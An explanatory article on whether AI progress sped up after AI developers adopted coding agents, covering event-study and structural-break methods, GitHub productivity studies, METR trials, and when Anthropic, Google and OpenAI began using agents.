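# Can faster AI progress be dated to when AI developers adopted coding agents?

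## What an event study is and what it would test at an AI developer

AI developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) began using coding agents in their own work in 2024 and 2025. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs code and works through a programming task in many steps. Autocomplete, by contrast, proposes only the next few lines, and a person has to copy a chatbot's answer into a program. Building an AI model takes a great deal of programming, so the agents may have sped up research on the next models. If they did, AI progress should have quickened some time after the companies adopted them. The usual statistical tool for testing this is an event study, which compares an outcome before and after a dated event, against an estimate of what would have happened without the event.

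In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's internal data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot settle the matter from the review itself. Outsiders have public test scores, release dates, some company statements and rough adoption dates, which makes timing one of the few things they can check for themselves.

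### One trend and one date

The simplest design follows a single outcome y, for one company or for the whole industry, and allows its trend to bend at a date T:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Here t is time in years, a is the starting level and b is the yearly gain before T. The last term is zero until T and then grows by c each year, so the yearly gain after T is b + c. If c is zero, the trend doesn't change at T. Suppose a score rose 10 points a year before T and 16 points a year after it. Then b is 10, c is 6, and two years after T the score is 12 points above the earlier trend line. The design estimates what would have happened without the event only by extending that line, so c also includes the effects of anything else that changed after T.

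Researchers in public health call this design an interrupted time series, and they often allow for a sudden jump as well as a bend. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, which concerns learning losses from school closures in the COVID-19 pandemic, gives the formula as

y = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·X + β₃·t·X

with t counted from the event and X equal to 0 before it and 1 after. The coefficient β₂ measures the jump, or level shift, and β₃ the change in slope. Two measurements on each side are the bare minimum for estimating the slopes, and with so few nobody could tell a bend from noise.

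*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) recommends the design for interventions with a clearly defined starting point. It also says analysts should propose the expected form of the effect beforehand, a step it calls "essential, yet often omitted". For coding agents, the natural prediction is a change in slope, since faster research would produce more improvement every month, whereas a single new training method could produce a jump. The date in the formula should also be some months after adoption, because research takes time to reach a released model. An analyst who picks that delay after seeing the curve can make almost any adoption date fit.

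A trend can also speed up without a bend. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has compared a straight line and a bent line with several smoothly accelerating curves, such as y = a + b·t + c·t². It also tried separate lines for reasoning models and for other models. (A reasoning model is trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts.) If progress follows a smooth curve, fitting a bent line to it will still produce a best value of T, even though nothing in particular happened on that date.

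### Many adopters at different dates

A stronger design uses many units, which may be people, firms or states, that adopt at different times. Those still waiting give an idea of how the earlier adopters would have fared without the new tool. In the version that Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, examine, the regression is

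yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₗ μₗ·Dᵢₜˡ + vᵢₜ

The term αᵢ absorbs permanent differences between units, λₜ absorbs anything that raises or lowers the outcome for every unit in period t, and vᵢₜ is noise. Dᵢₜˡ equals 1 when unit i is l periods away from its own adoption and 0 otherwise, so each distance from adoption has its own coefficient μₗ. Analysts usually leave out the period just before adoption and measure the others against it. They plot the coefficients in order of l. If adoption causes a lasting gain, the points before adoption should lie flat and the points after it should rise.

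That picture supports a causal claim if two conditions hold. The first, which Abraham and Sun call parallel trends, is that without the event, average outcomes would have changed by the same amount in early adopters, late adopters and any non-adopters. The second is that the event has no effect before it happens. In their example, this condition fails because people know about a sales tax rise in advance and change their spending before it takes effect. A developer that expects much better agents next quarter might likewise change its plans this quarter.

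Parallel trends also assumes that no other change affects the adopters at the same date. If a company doubles its computing power in the same quarter that it gives its engineers coding agents, and its models then improve faster, a regression on dates alone cannot show how much of the gain came from each. An industry-wide change is less of a problem in this design than in the single series, because λₜ removes its effect, but only if it helps every company equally.

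The analyst must also know the adoption dates. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) works out what happens when the recorded dates are wrong. If some units in the comparison group have already adopted, their gains are subtracted from the estimated effect. That error is easy to make at AI developers, because use spread team by team and companies seldom published a start date.

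Even with perfect dates, a simple regression can give the wrong answer when units adopt at different times. Gardner (2022), in *Two-stage differences in differences*, summarises the econometrician Andrew Goodman-Bacon's explanation that the usual estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups and two periods. Some of those comparisons use early adopters as controls for late ones. For example, suppose company A adopts at the start of 2024 and company B a year later, and agents add 10 points in the first year of use and another 10 in the second. Both companies then gain 10 points from the agents during 2025, so comparing B with A puts B's effect at zero. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) measured the problem in data on minimum-wage rises in US states. About 20% of the weight fell on comparisons that used states with an earlier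 rise as controls, and these gave an average estimate of −0.006. The comparisons without this problem gave +0.006.

Estimating a separate coefficient for each period does not fix this problem. Abraham and Sun proved that the coefficient for one period can include effects from other periods, so a plot may show a trend before adoption when there was none. In their data on 2,813 hospital patients, a hospital stay appeared to lower a patient's own medical spending in the conventional regression, but their corrected estimate had the opposite sign. The correction compares each group of adopters with units that never adopt or, if every unit eventually adopts, with the last to do so. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2021), a survey of the field, explains this correction.

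A flat line before the event, which researchers often cite to defend parallel trends, is weaker support than it looks. Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* re-examined 12 economics papers and calculated how steep a pre-existing trend could be and still escape detection half the time. In the worst case, a trend of that size produced a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 24% of the time. The reason is that, with one period before the event, one after it, equal noise in both and no true effect, a steady trend is as likely to be detected after the event as before it. If the test misses the trend half the time, the analyst will also mistake it for an effect half the time. Discarding the studies that fail the test can make the problem worse, because the remaining studies include those in which chance hid the trend.

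A bend in the plot can also come from the method used to produce it. Roth (2024) found that plots from some of the newer, corrected methods can show a bend at the event date where the older regression shows a straight line, because the newer methods calculate the points before the event differently from the points after it.

### Fixing the date or searching for it

An analyst can take T from records of adoption or estimate it as the date at which a bend fits the data best. The two methods need different standards of proof. When the date is fixed in advance, the classic test is economist Gregory Chow's, which compares the errors from fitting a single line with the errors from a fit whose coefficients can change at T. A large enough reduction in the errors counts as evidence of a break.

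A search repeats that calculation at every candidate date and keeps the largest result. The more dates one tries, the larger that result tends to be, even if the data contain only noise. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out the statistics for this case. The usual theory fails because there is no break date to estimate if there is no break. Hansen (2012), in a set of lectures called *Structural Breaks*, gives 12.16 as the value that a searched test on one coefficient must exceed at the 1% level, compared with about 6.6 for a date fixed in advance. Even the stricter values assume that the explanatory variables behave the same way over time. In a trend line the explanatory variable is time itself, so the analyst has to find a threshold in another way, for instance by simulating many series without a break and searching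 each of them.

Hansen's own example shows how much this can matter. He searched for a break in a seven-coefficient model of US economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The standard formula for searched breaks gave a p-value of 0.008, which looks decisive, but a simulation gave 0.106, which most economists would not count as a finding. Hansen had around 200 quarters of data, whereas Epoch AI had 17 data points when it searched 5,000 candidate dates for a bend in the best AI scores and settled on April 2024.

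Even when a break is real, its date can be uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, a period that includes several possible causes. For Hansen's growth series, one method gave a range of 1979 to 1982 and another gave 1981 to 2011.

A search can also miss a break. Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of the observations, because a break too near either end gives misleading estimates. In a monthly series from January 2022 to October 2026, that removes nearly nine months at the end, so the search would not consider a change in the spring of 2026. A large early break can also hide a later one, because a search for a single break will settle on only one of them. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) supplied the theory for testing how many breaks a series has and estimating where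 they lie. Looking for an effect of coding agents after the 2024 speed-up requires testing for multiple breaks, or at least splitting the series and searching the later part separately.

Economists have faced much the same problem with productivity. Hansen (2001) applied these methods to US manufacturing labour productivity in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*. The methods can show whether growth changed and roughly when, but identifying the cause requires other evidence.

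An analyst avoids the penalty for searching over dates only by fixing the date before seeing the data. Someone who sees a curve turn upwards in October 2025 and then looks for a product launch that autumn has also searched, so the penalty should still apply.

### What to measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). GPT-4 scored 125.8 at its release in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The scores have errors of several points, so a bend in the trend that depends on one or two models is weak evidence that the pace of progress changed.

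METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. An emptysqua.re review of METR's original paper gives the example of speeding up a particular Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a human specialist about eight hours. Because horizons grow by doubling, analysts fit the trend to their logarithm. If the doubling time falls from eight months to four, the slope of that trend doubles. Estimates of the longest horizons are imprecise. In a table of METR's figures that Epoch AI compiled, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 289 minutes and an interval from 109 to 1,225. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

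Code merged is the amount of new code that a company's staff accept into its shared codebase. It reacts quickly and closely reflects the coding agents' own work, but this closeness is also a weakness, because code merged can grow more than research does. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

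Releases are finished products, either software that programmers ship or new AI models. They are closer to what people care about than lines of code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that coding tools raised programmers' releases by far less than their coding activity. Counts of AI model releases are also an imperfect measure of research speed, because the company decides what to release and when. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. A company can shorten the gaps between releases by shipping smaller improvements, without doing research any faster.

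### Why AI developers are a hard case

The handful of companies that train frontier models all adopted coding agents within about two years, leaving none without them as a comparison. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) proves that if every unit eventually adopts, and the analyst puts no limits on how the effect may vary before and after adoption, the data cannot determine the path of the effect.

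Their example has two units, one that adopts in period 2 and one that adopts in period 4. Each unit's outcome is the number of periods since it adopted, t − E, where t is the current period and E is the adoption period. The outcome is negative before adoption. One interpretation is that adoption matters and its coefficient grows by one every period. Another is that adoption has no effect, and the outcome is an upward trend shared by both units, t, minus a fixed number for each unit, E. Both interpretations fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

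An analyst can choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by assuming that adoption has no effect before it happens. This works only while at least one company has yet to adopt, because that company shows how fast progress would have been without agents. If the agents' effect takes many months to reach a released model, the last company may adopt before the first one's gains are visible. The companies also watch one another closely, so a method that one develops faster with agents may soon improve its rivals' models, which would shrink the measured difference between them.

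If all the companies adopted coding agents at about the same time, even this comparison is impossible. Abraham and Sun note that when all units adopt on one date, time since adoption and calendar time increase together, so the effect can't be separated from any other trend. The analyst can then only compare progress after adoption with the earlier trend carried forward. At a company such as Anthropic, that design could at most show that the slope rose after a delay specified in advance, and the agents would still be only one possible cause.

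Conditions for an event study are much better outside the AI developers. Demirer and colleagues had data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and usage logs from the AI tools.

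## Event studies of coding agents where adoption dates are known

Demirer and colleagues used traces left by coding tools to date when each programmer they studied adopted them. For GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, they used Microsoft's internal records of subscriptions and use. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they used the day a programmer first changed a public CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent. For OpenAI's Codex, they used the date of the programmer's earliest proposed change with the prefix "codex/", which Codex adds to changes it proposes.

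They sorted the tools into three generations: autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents that complete a task unsupervised and return the changes for review. To study autocomplete, they used data on people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered no other AI tool. For both kinds of agent, they used data on people who adopted them in 2025.

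### Choosing a comparison group

Programmers who showed no public sign of using an agent in 2025 would make a poor comparison group, because many of them may have been using one anyway. When Demirer and colleagues checked GitHub's internal records for November 2025, they found that only 24% of the people using autonomous agents could be identified from public traces. Hidden users in the comparison group would make the agents look less useful than they were. But people who still hadn't adopted agents may have been less active programmers to begin with, which would bias the comparison in the agents' favor.

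Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by matching each adopter with someone who never adopted any of the tools, was active in the same calendar week one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits (saved bundles of changes to a program) over the previous 11 weeks. Someone who started using Claude Code in June 2025 was therefore matched with someone from June 2024, before Claude Code existed. Using the same calendar week also balances out the effects of holidays and university terms.

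For each week after adoption, they divided each person's output by that person's earlier average, then subtracted the partner's ratio from the adopter's. Suppose an adopter goes from 5 commits a week to 12 while the partner goes from 5 to 6. The adopter's ratio is 2.4 and the partner's is 1.2, so the estimated effect is 1.2, or 120%. Before adoption, the average difference stayed flat for every outcome they measured.

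Going back a year means the comparison no longer cancels out changes specific to 2025. If output grew faster during 2025 than during 2024 for some other reason, such as better chatbots, the estimate of the agents' effect would include that extra growth.

People may also adopt a tool because they are about to be busy. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. The estimated effect on commits after 21 to 30 weeks was 23% for Docker and 109% for interactive agents. Docker itself may have caused some of the 23%, so the researchers treat that figure as the most that busy spells could explain.

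Programmers sometimes adopt a coding agent because they are starting a new project. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 programmers who adopted Claude Code at different times, and used those who had not yet adopted it as controls. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a person worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About two-thirds of the rise remained when they removed every commit that listed Claude as a co-author. But someone may install Claude Code because they have decided to build an app in an unfamiliar language. The project would then explain both the adoption and the new language. A flat trend in the number of languages before adoption would not rule this out, because the project and the agent arrive together. Quispe and Xu therefore call their results associations.

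### From code to releases

The headline figures in Demirer and colleagues' paper add together the effects of the three generations. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%, autocomplete and interactive agents by 140%, and all three by 180%. All three together raised the number of projects a person works on by only about 50%, and releases by 30%. The table gives the estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project, usually after someone else has reviewed it.

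| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The sums combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025, so they don't describe any one group of programmers. The sum for releases also leaves out autonomous agents. Comparing interactive agents alone is fairer, and the decline is still steep, from 109% for commits to 20% for releases.

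Even the 20% may be too high. Docker, the tool without AI, had an estimated effect of 12% on releases, more than half the estimate for interactive agents and slightly above that for autocomplete. The estimates also vary by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to roughly zero for Codex and for Copilot's interactive agent. They cover only people who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which for Claude Code was 2,800 of about 17,000 adopters. The evidence that agents raise releases is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they raise commits.

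Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human work. If a tool multiplies output at one stage by Gₛ₋₁, and human work at the next stage stays the same, output there is multiplied by

Gₛ = [θ·Gₛ₋₁^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in its input from the previous stage, and σ is how easily more of that input can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula stage by stage predicts 1.54 times as many files (1.51 measured), 1.30 times as many commits (1.36 measured) and 1.09 times as many releases (1.10 measured). With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at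 the next stage by only 59%.

The close fit is not strong evidence for the model, because Demirer and colleagues chose two values to match five numbers. With the same values, the model predicts much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests for interactive agents than they measured. They take this as a sign that agents also help with later stages. If so, the gap between code and releases could narrow as agents improve.

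*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents a bottleneck of this kind at an unnamed software company. The study covers 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Compared with early 2025, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to software. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

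The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. But people had usually reviewed a merged pull request less thoroughly in 2026 than in 2024. A count of merged code can therefore start to measure something different during the same period in which an analyst is looking for a change in trend.

### Projects that already used AI tools

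How much a coding agent adds depends partly on what people were using before. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, tested this on open-source repositories. They dated adoption to the month of a repository's first pull request from an agent. Of the repositories, 401 had no trace of AI-equipped code editors, and 117 had such traces before their first agent pull request. The researchers matched each group with similar repositories that had the same history of AI editors, then applied the method of Borusyak and colleagues, which estimates what would have happened without agents using only data from repositories that had not yet adopted them.

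In projects that were new to AI, commits rose by 36% on average and lines added by 77%. The gains were largest in the month of adoption, when commits roughly doubled and lines added roughly tripled. Lines added stayed at least 49% above the expected level for the next six months.

In projects with earlier AI tools, commits rose by only 3% on average. They were 16% to 28% above the expected level in the first three months but about 35% below it by the sixth. The group is small, and the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly −14% to +23% for the average effect, so a moderate gain is still possible. These projects were also far more popular and busier than the others, which may have limited how quickly they could accept an agent's changes.

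Code in both groups became harder to maintain. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by about 18%, and a complexity score, which measures how hard the code is to follow, rose by about 39%. In the projects with earlier AI tools, the rise in warnings was not statistically significant. Their complexity score was also above the expected level two months before adoption, so either the agents were not the whole cause or people had started using them before the recorded date.

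The sample also includes only repositories with at least ten pull requests from agents. This excludes projects that tried an agent and soon gave up, which may make the average gains look larger than they were.

### One date for a whole company

The company that He and colleagues studied had a date that looks ideal for an event study. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026, the average active programmer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025.

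Yet he and colleagues estimate that the change linked to June 2025 itself was only about 10%, and they could not separate it from anything else that changed across the company at the time. Using one date for the whole company also mixes people who had used AI for months with people who had not started, which makes any jump at adoption look gradual. They therefore dated each person's adoption from their first recorded use of Claude Code or Cursor, an AI-equipped code editor.

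The estimated effect was smaller than the raw doubling and depended on the method. Comparing each person before and after adoption, while allowing for one company-wide shift in June 2025, gave an average gain of 42%. Allowing for company-wide changes in every month reduced it to 22%. Two newer methods that never use earlier adopters as controls gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimates differ because output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, including among people who had not yet adopted, and the newer methods count none of that shared rise as an effect of adoption. He and colleagues think this understates an effect that grows with use. Their main estimate for April 2026, which allows for such growth, is a gain of 46%.

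Some apparent non-users were using AI. Of the 113 people with no logged use, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written. Another 87 people had submitted one before their first logged use. Correcting both errors raised the simplest estimate from 42% to 51%. The researchers had the company's own usage records, so an outsider working from press reports should expect larger errors.

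Output rose by about 12% when a person started using AI. In the month-by-month estimates, it reached 1.5 times its pre-adoption level after three months and 2 times after nine, so a study that stopped after a few weeks would have missed most of the gain.

The slow rise could have happened because people became better at using the agents or because the agents improved. Demirer and colleagues favour the second explanation. They followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch and found that the effect levelled off over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. There was no such rise in the effect of autocomplete on its early adopters in 2022, when the underlying model did not change.

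He and colleagues tried a similar test without a clear result. They looked for jumps after three model releases, but they found an equally large jump after a made-up release date in August 2025, because AI use was climbing throughout the period. Demirer and colleagues' test has a related weakness, because everyone in it started at about the same time and so gained practice as the models improved. The timing of the rise points more to better models than to practice, but a single group of early adopters is not enough to be sure.

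### A trial in which people avoided working without AI

Randomising access to a tool avoids the problem that people may adopt it just when they are about to produce more. METR (2026) ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source programmers listed tasks in advance, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

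The studies measured different things, so that result may not contradict the large gains on GitHub. METR measured the time to finish a chosen task, whereas commits measure how much a person produces in a week, including in any extra hours worked. METR also studied experienced people working on established projects, the group one would expect to gain least. Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of programmers and by 62% among the most active. He and colleagues found a gain of 44% in newer repositories, but only 12% in those from before 2022, which was not statistically significant.

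In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR said in February 2026 that these results are an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. More people were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another never completed a task for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. People who ran several agents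 at once had difficulty saying how long each task had taken.

The missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true gain is likely to be larger than its estimate. The main risk in the event studies is overstating the gain, because people who adopt an agent at the start of a busy period make it look more effective than it is. The two kinds of study can't provide lower and upper limits on the same number, however, because METR's measures time per task and the event studies measure the amount produced.

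### Applying the design to AI developers

An AI developer could date adoption as the company in He and colleagues' study did, by recording when each employee first used an agent and how much they have used it since. Outsiders have at best a launch date or an announcement. At the company in the study, output barely changed at the announcement but had doubled ten months later.

The sizes of the effects are harder to apply to AI developers. These studies cover people who write ordinary software, but much of the code at an AI developer is for running experiments, which also need computing power and someone to decide what to test. Gains shrank between code and releases, which is a reason to expect that a company merging several times as much code will improve its models by much less. We can't tell from this how much less, because the model behind the finding is based on autocomplete users in 2022.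 Like the projects that already had AI tools, staff at AI developers had chatbots and autocomplete before they had agents, so their first use of an agent may have changed their output less than it would for someone new to AI.

A company could learn far more by giving a new agent to its teams at different times, in random order. He and colleagues recommend staggered rollouts to separate the effect of accumulated use from that of better models. Suppose every team completes 10 experiments a week. Half of the teams get the agent in January and complete 14 a week by March, while the others, still without it, complete 12 because the company has bought more computing power. The agent's estimated effect is 2 experiments a week, or 20% of the starting level, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would have put it at 40%.

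Random adoption order matters because the keenest people otherwise tend to adopt first. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers before they used AI. Random order would also stop teams from adopting an agent just as they begin a project that suits it.

METR has considered randomising by person, with each participant using AI for everything or for nothing. It expects this to reduce the problem of missing tasks but worsen the problem of missing people. An employer has an advantage because it decides which tools its staff can use. It also need not take agents away from anyone, since waiting teams could keep the current model while other teams try the new one. Both groups would have similar experience with agents, so the difference between them would come mostly from the new model.

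If gains take nine months to build up, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied, staggering adoption by six weeks would capture only the first part of them. But few AI developers would want to hold back their best tool for most of a year while competing with one another.

Having few teams also limits how strong the evidence can be. With eight teams, there are 70 ways to choose the four that go first. An analyst can compare the actual result with the results all 70 choices would have given, but even the most extreme result has a one-sided p-value of 1 in 70, or 1.4%. With six teams, three of which go first, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 20, or 5%.

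Teams at one company also affect one another. If the first teams to adopt the agent produce so much code that reviewing it slows down the teams still waiting for it, the agent looks better than it is. It looks worse than it is if the first teams build faster training software and share it, because the waiting teams then speed up too. The analyst could reduce this problem by keeping teams that work closely together in the same group, but that leaves fewer groups to compare.

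The outcome would also have to be something measured separately for each team, such as the number of completed experiments or the time taken to test an idea. All the teams contribute to the same model, so its benchmark scores and release date cannot be used to compare teams that had the agent with teams that did not. A staggered rollout could therefore measure how much agents speed up research inside the company, but not, by itself, how much sooner the next model arrives.

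## When AI developers began using coding agents

No AI developer is known to have given its staff coding agents in random order, so outsiders have to date adoption from interviews, product announcements and financial filings. These often refer to different stages of adoption. A few engineers may have a prototype months before their colleagues do. The public launch comes later still, and the agent may not do much of the work until many months after that. At Anthropic, about a year passed between the prototype and heavy use.

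### Claude Code before its public launch

Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, joined Anthropic in September 2024, according to Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview from about May 2026. To learn how programs send requests to Claude, he built a small tool that ran in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. On Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast episode from May 2025, Cherny said he began using the tool every day once he let it run commands and write code. He gave it to his team, and then Anthropic opened it to all its engineers and researchers.

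Platformer reports that Cherny worked on the tool for a couple of months before releasing it inside Anthropic, which suggests that release was around November 2024. It also reports that 20% of the company's engineers used the tool on the first day. The interviewer, Casey Newton, said he had read that half the engineering team was using it within five days, which Cherny neither confirmed nor corrected.

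Another interview transcript, published by Versolexis, supports the date. Cherny recalled that Anthropic reviewed Claude Code for public launch "in December or November 2024". By then, the number of daily users inside the company was rising so steeply that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use it. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) gives much the same account from its own interview with Cherny. Claude Code was therefore probably in wide use at Anthropic by the end of 2024, two or three months before customers could try it.

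Nearly all of this relies on Cherny's memory, and he was describing the success of his own product. It's also unclear what counts as the internal release. Cherny told Platformer that the tool spread over several weeks, starting with the people who sat near him, which doesn't sound like a release that 20% of engineers took up in a day. There may have been an informal release before the official one. Cat Wu, now Claude Code's product manager, backs up part of his account. She said on Latent Space that the company decided to invest in the tool because all its researchers were using it, but she gave no date.

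The best evidence written at the time is Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title published that day, dates the announcement to 24 February 2025. It described Claude Code as already "indispensable for our team" and promised customers the same tools that Anthropic used to build and improve Claude. The announcement was marketing, and "our team" could mean a handful of people, but it shows that Anthropic was using the agent in its own AI development before the launch.

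Claude Code may not have been the first coding agent used at Anthropic. When the Latent Space hosts asked how it compared with its rivals Cursor, Aider and Devin, Cherny replied that Anthropic's staff used all these tools too.

### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

Anthropic's staff used the tool widely in late 2024, but Claude apparently wrote little of the company's code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before the February 2025 launch and over 80% in May 2026. Staff may have used the early tool mostly to find bugs or understand existing code. Cherny told Platformer that the model available when he started, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do little more than "fancy autocomplete". Anthropic may also not have been tracking the agent's code properly yet.

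The public argument has been about a different number, the share of code written by AI. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that this would reach 90% within three to six months. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

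Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, estimated that AI wrote about 90% of merged code on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. Counting all useful code, including single-use scripts, would bring the company-wide share closer to 90%. Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so readers can't fully check its estimate.

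Anthropic's later explanation supports the distinction Redwood made. The company says its leaders' figure of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, whereas its figure of over 80% counts only lines merged into production. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because people did not write all of the remaining lines. For example, if Anthropic merges 1,000 lines, of which Claude wrote 820, ordinary software generated 80 and people wrote 100, Claude's share is 82% of all lines but 89% of those written by Claude or a person.

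The newest figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and that nobody outside Anthropic has verified several of its operating figures. Some of the apparent rise from 80% in May to 90% in September could therefore come from a change in what Anthropic counted.

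Even a precise figure for the share of code written by AI would be a poor measure of how much faster people work. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes 100 and an agent adds 900, AI writes 90% of the code and total output is ten times as high. If she writes 10 and the agent writes 90, AI's share is still 90% but output hasn't changed. Redwood guessed that a 90% share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive, because agents make it easy to produce code of very little value.

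One reader replied that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so such a small gain would mean that quality had fallen sharply. He expected at least a fourfold gain. But code that works well can still be unimportant. In a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025), respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. That work included exploratory research, which may be valuable, and extras such as interactive charts.

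### Google and OpenAI

Google has reported how much of its new code AI generates, but not when its AI researchers began using agents. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than 25% of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google put the share at 50% in the fall of 2025 and at 75% in April 2026.

Pichai's October 2024 figure of 25% probably measures mostly autocomplete. When he updated it in April 2025, he described it as the share of code for which people had accepted AI suggestions. Google also didn't announce Jules, its coding agent, until December 2024, two months after his original statement. In June 2024, Google's engineers had reported that autocomplete alone supplied half of the characters in new code, excluding pasted text. The two figures were calculated differently, so the lower one in October doesn't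 show that AI use had fallen.

By 2026, a large part of the 75% may have come from agents, but Google's figures don't show when agents overtook autocomplete. The figures also cover all of Google, and only a small part of its staff work at Google DeepMind, which develops its frontier models.

The name Codex is easy to misinterpret because OpenAI first gave it to a 2021 model that powered GitHub Copilot's autocomplete. OpenAI launched the cloud-based coding agent of the same name on 16 May 2025. The company said at the time that its technical teams were already using the agent every day, mainly for repetitive tasks such as renaming things and writing tests, but it did not say when they had started. In October 2025 it reported that nearly all its engineers used Codex, up from just over half in July.

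| Event | Date | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
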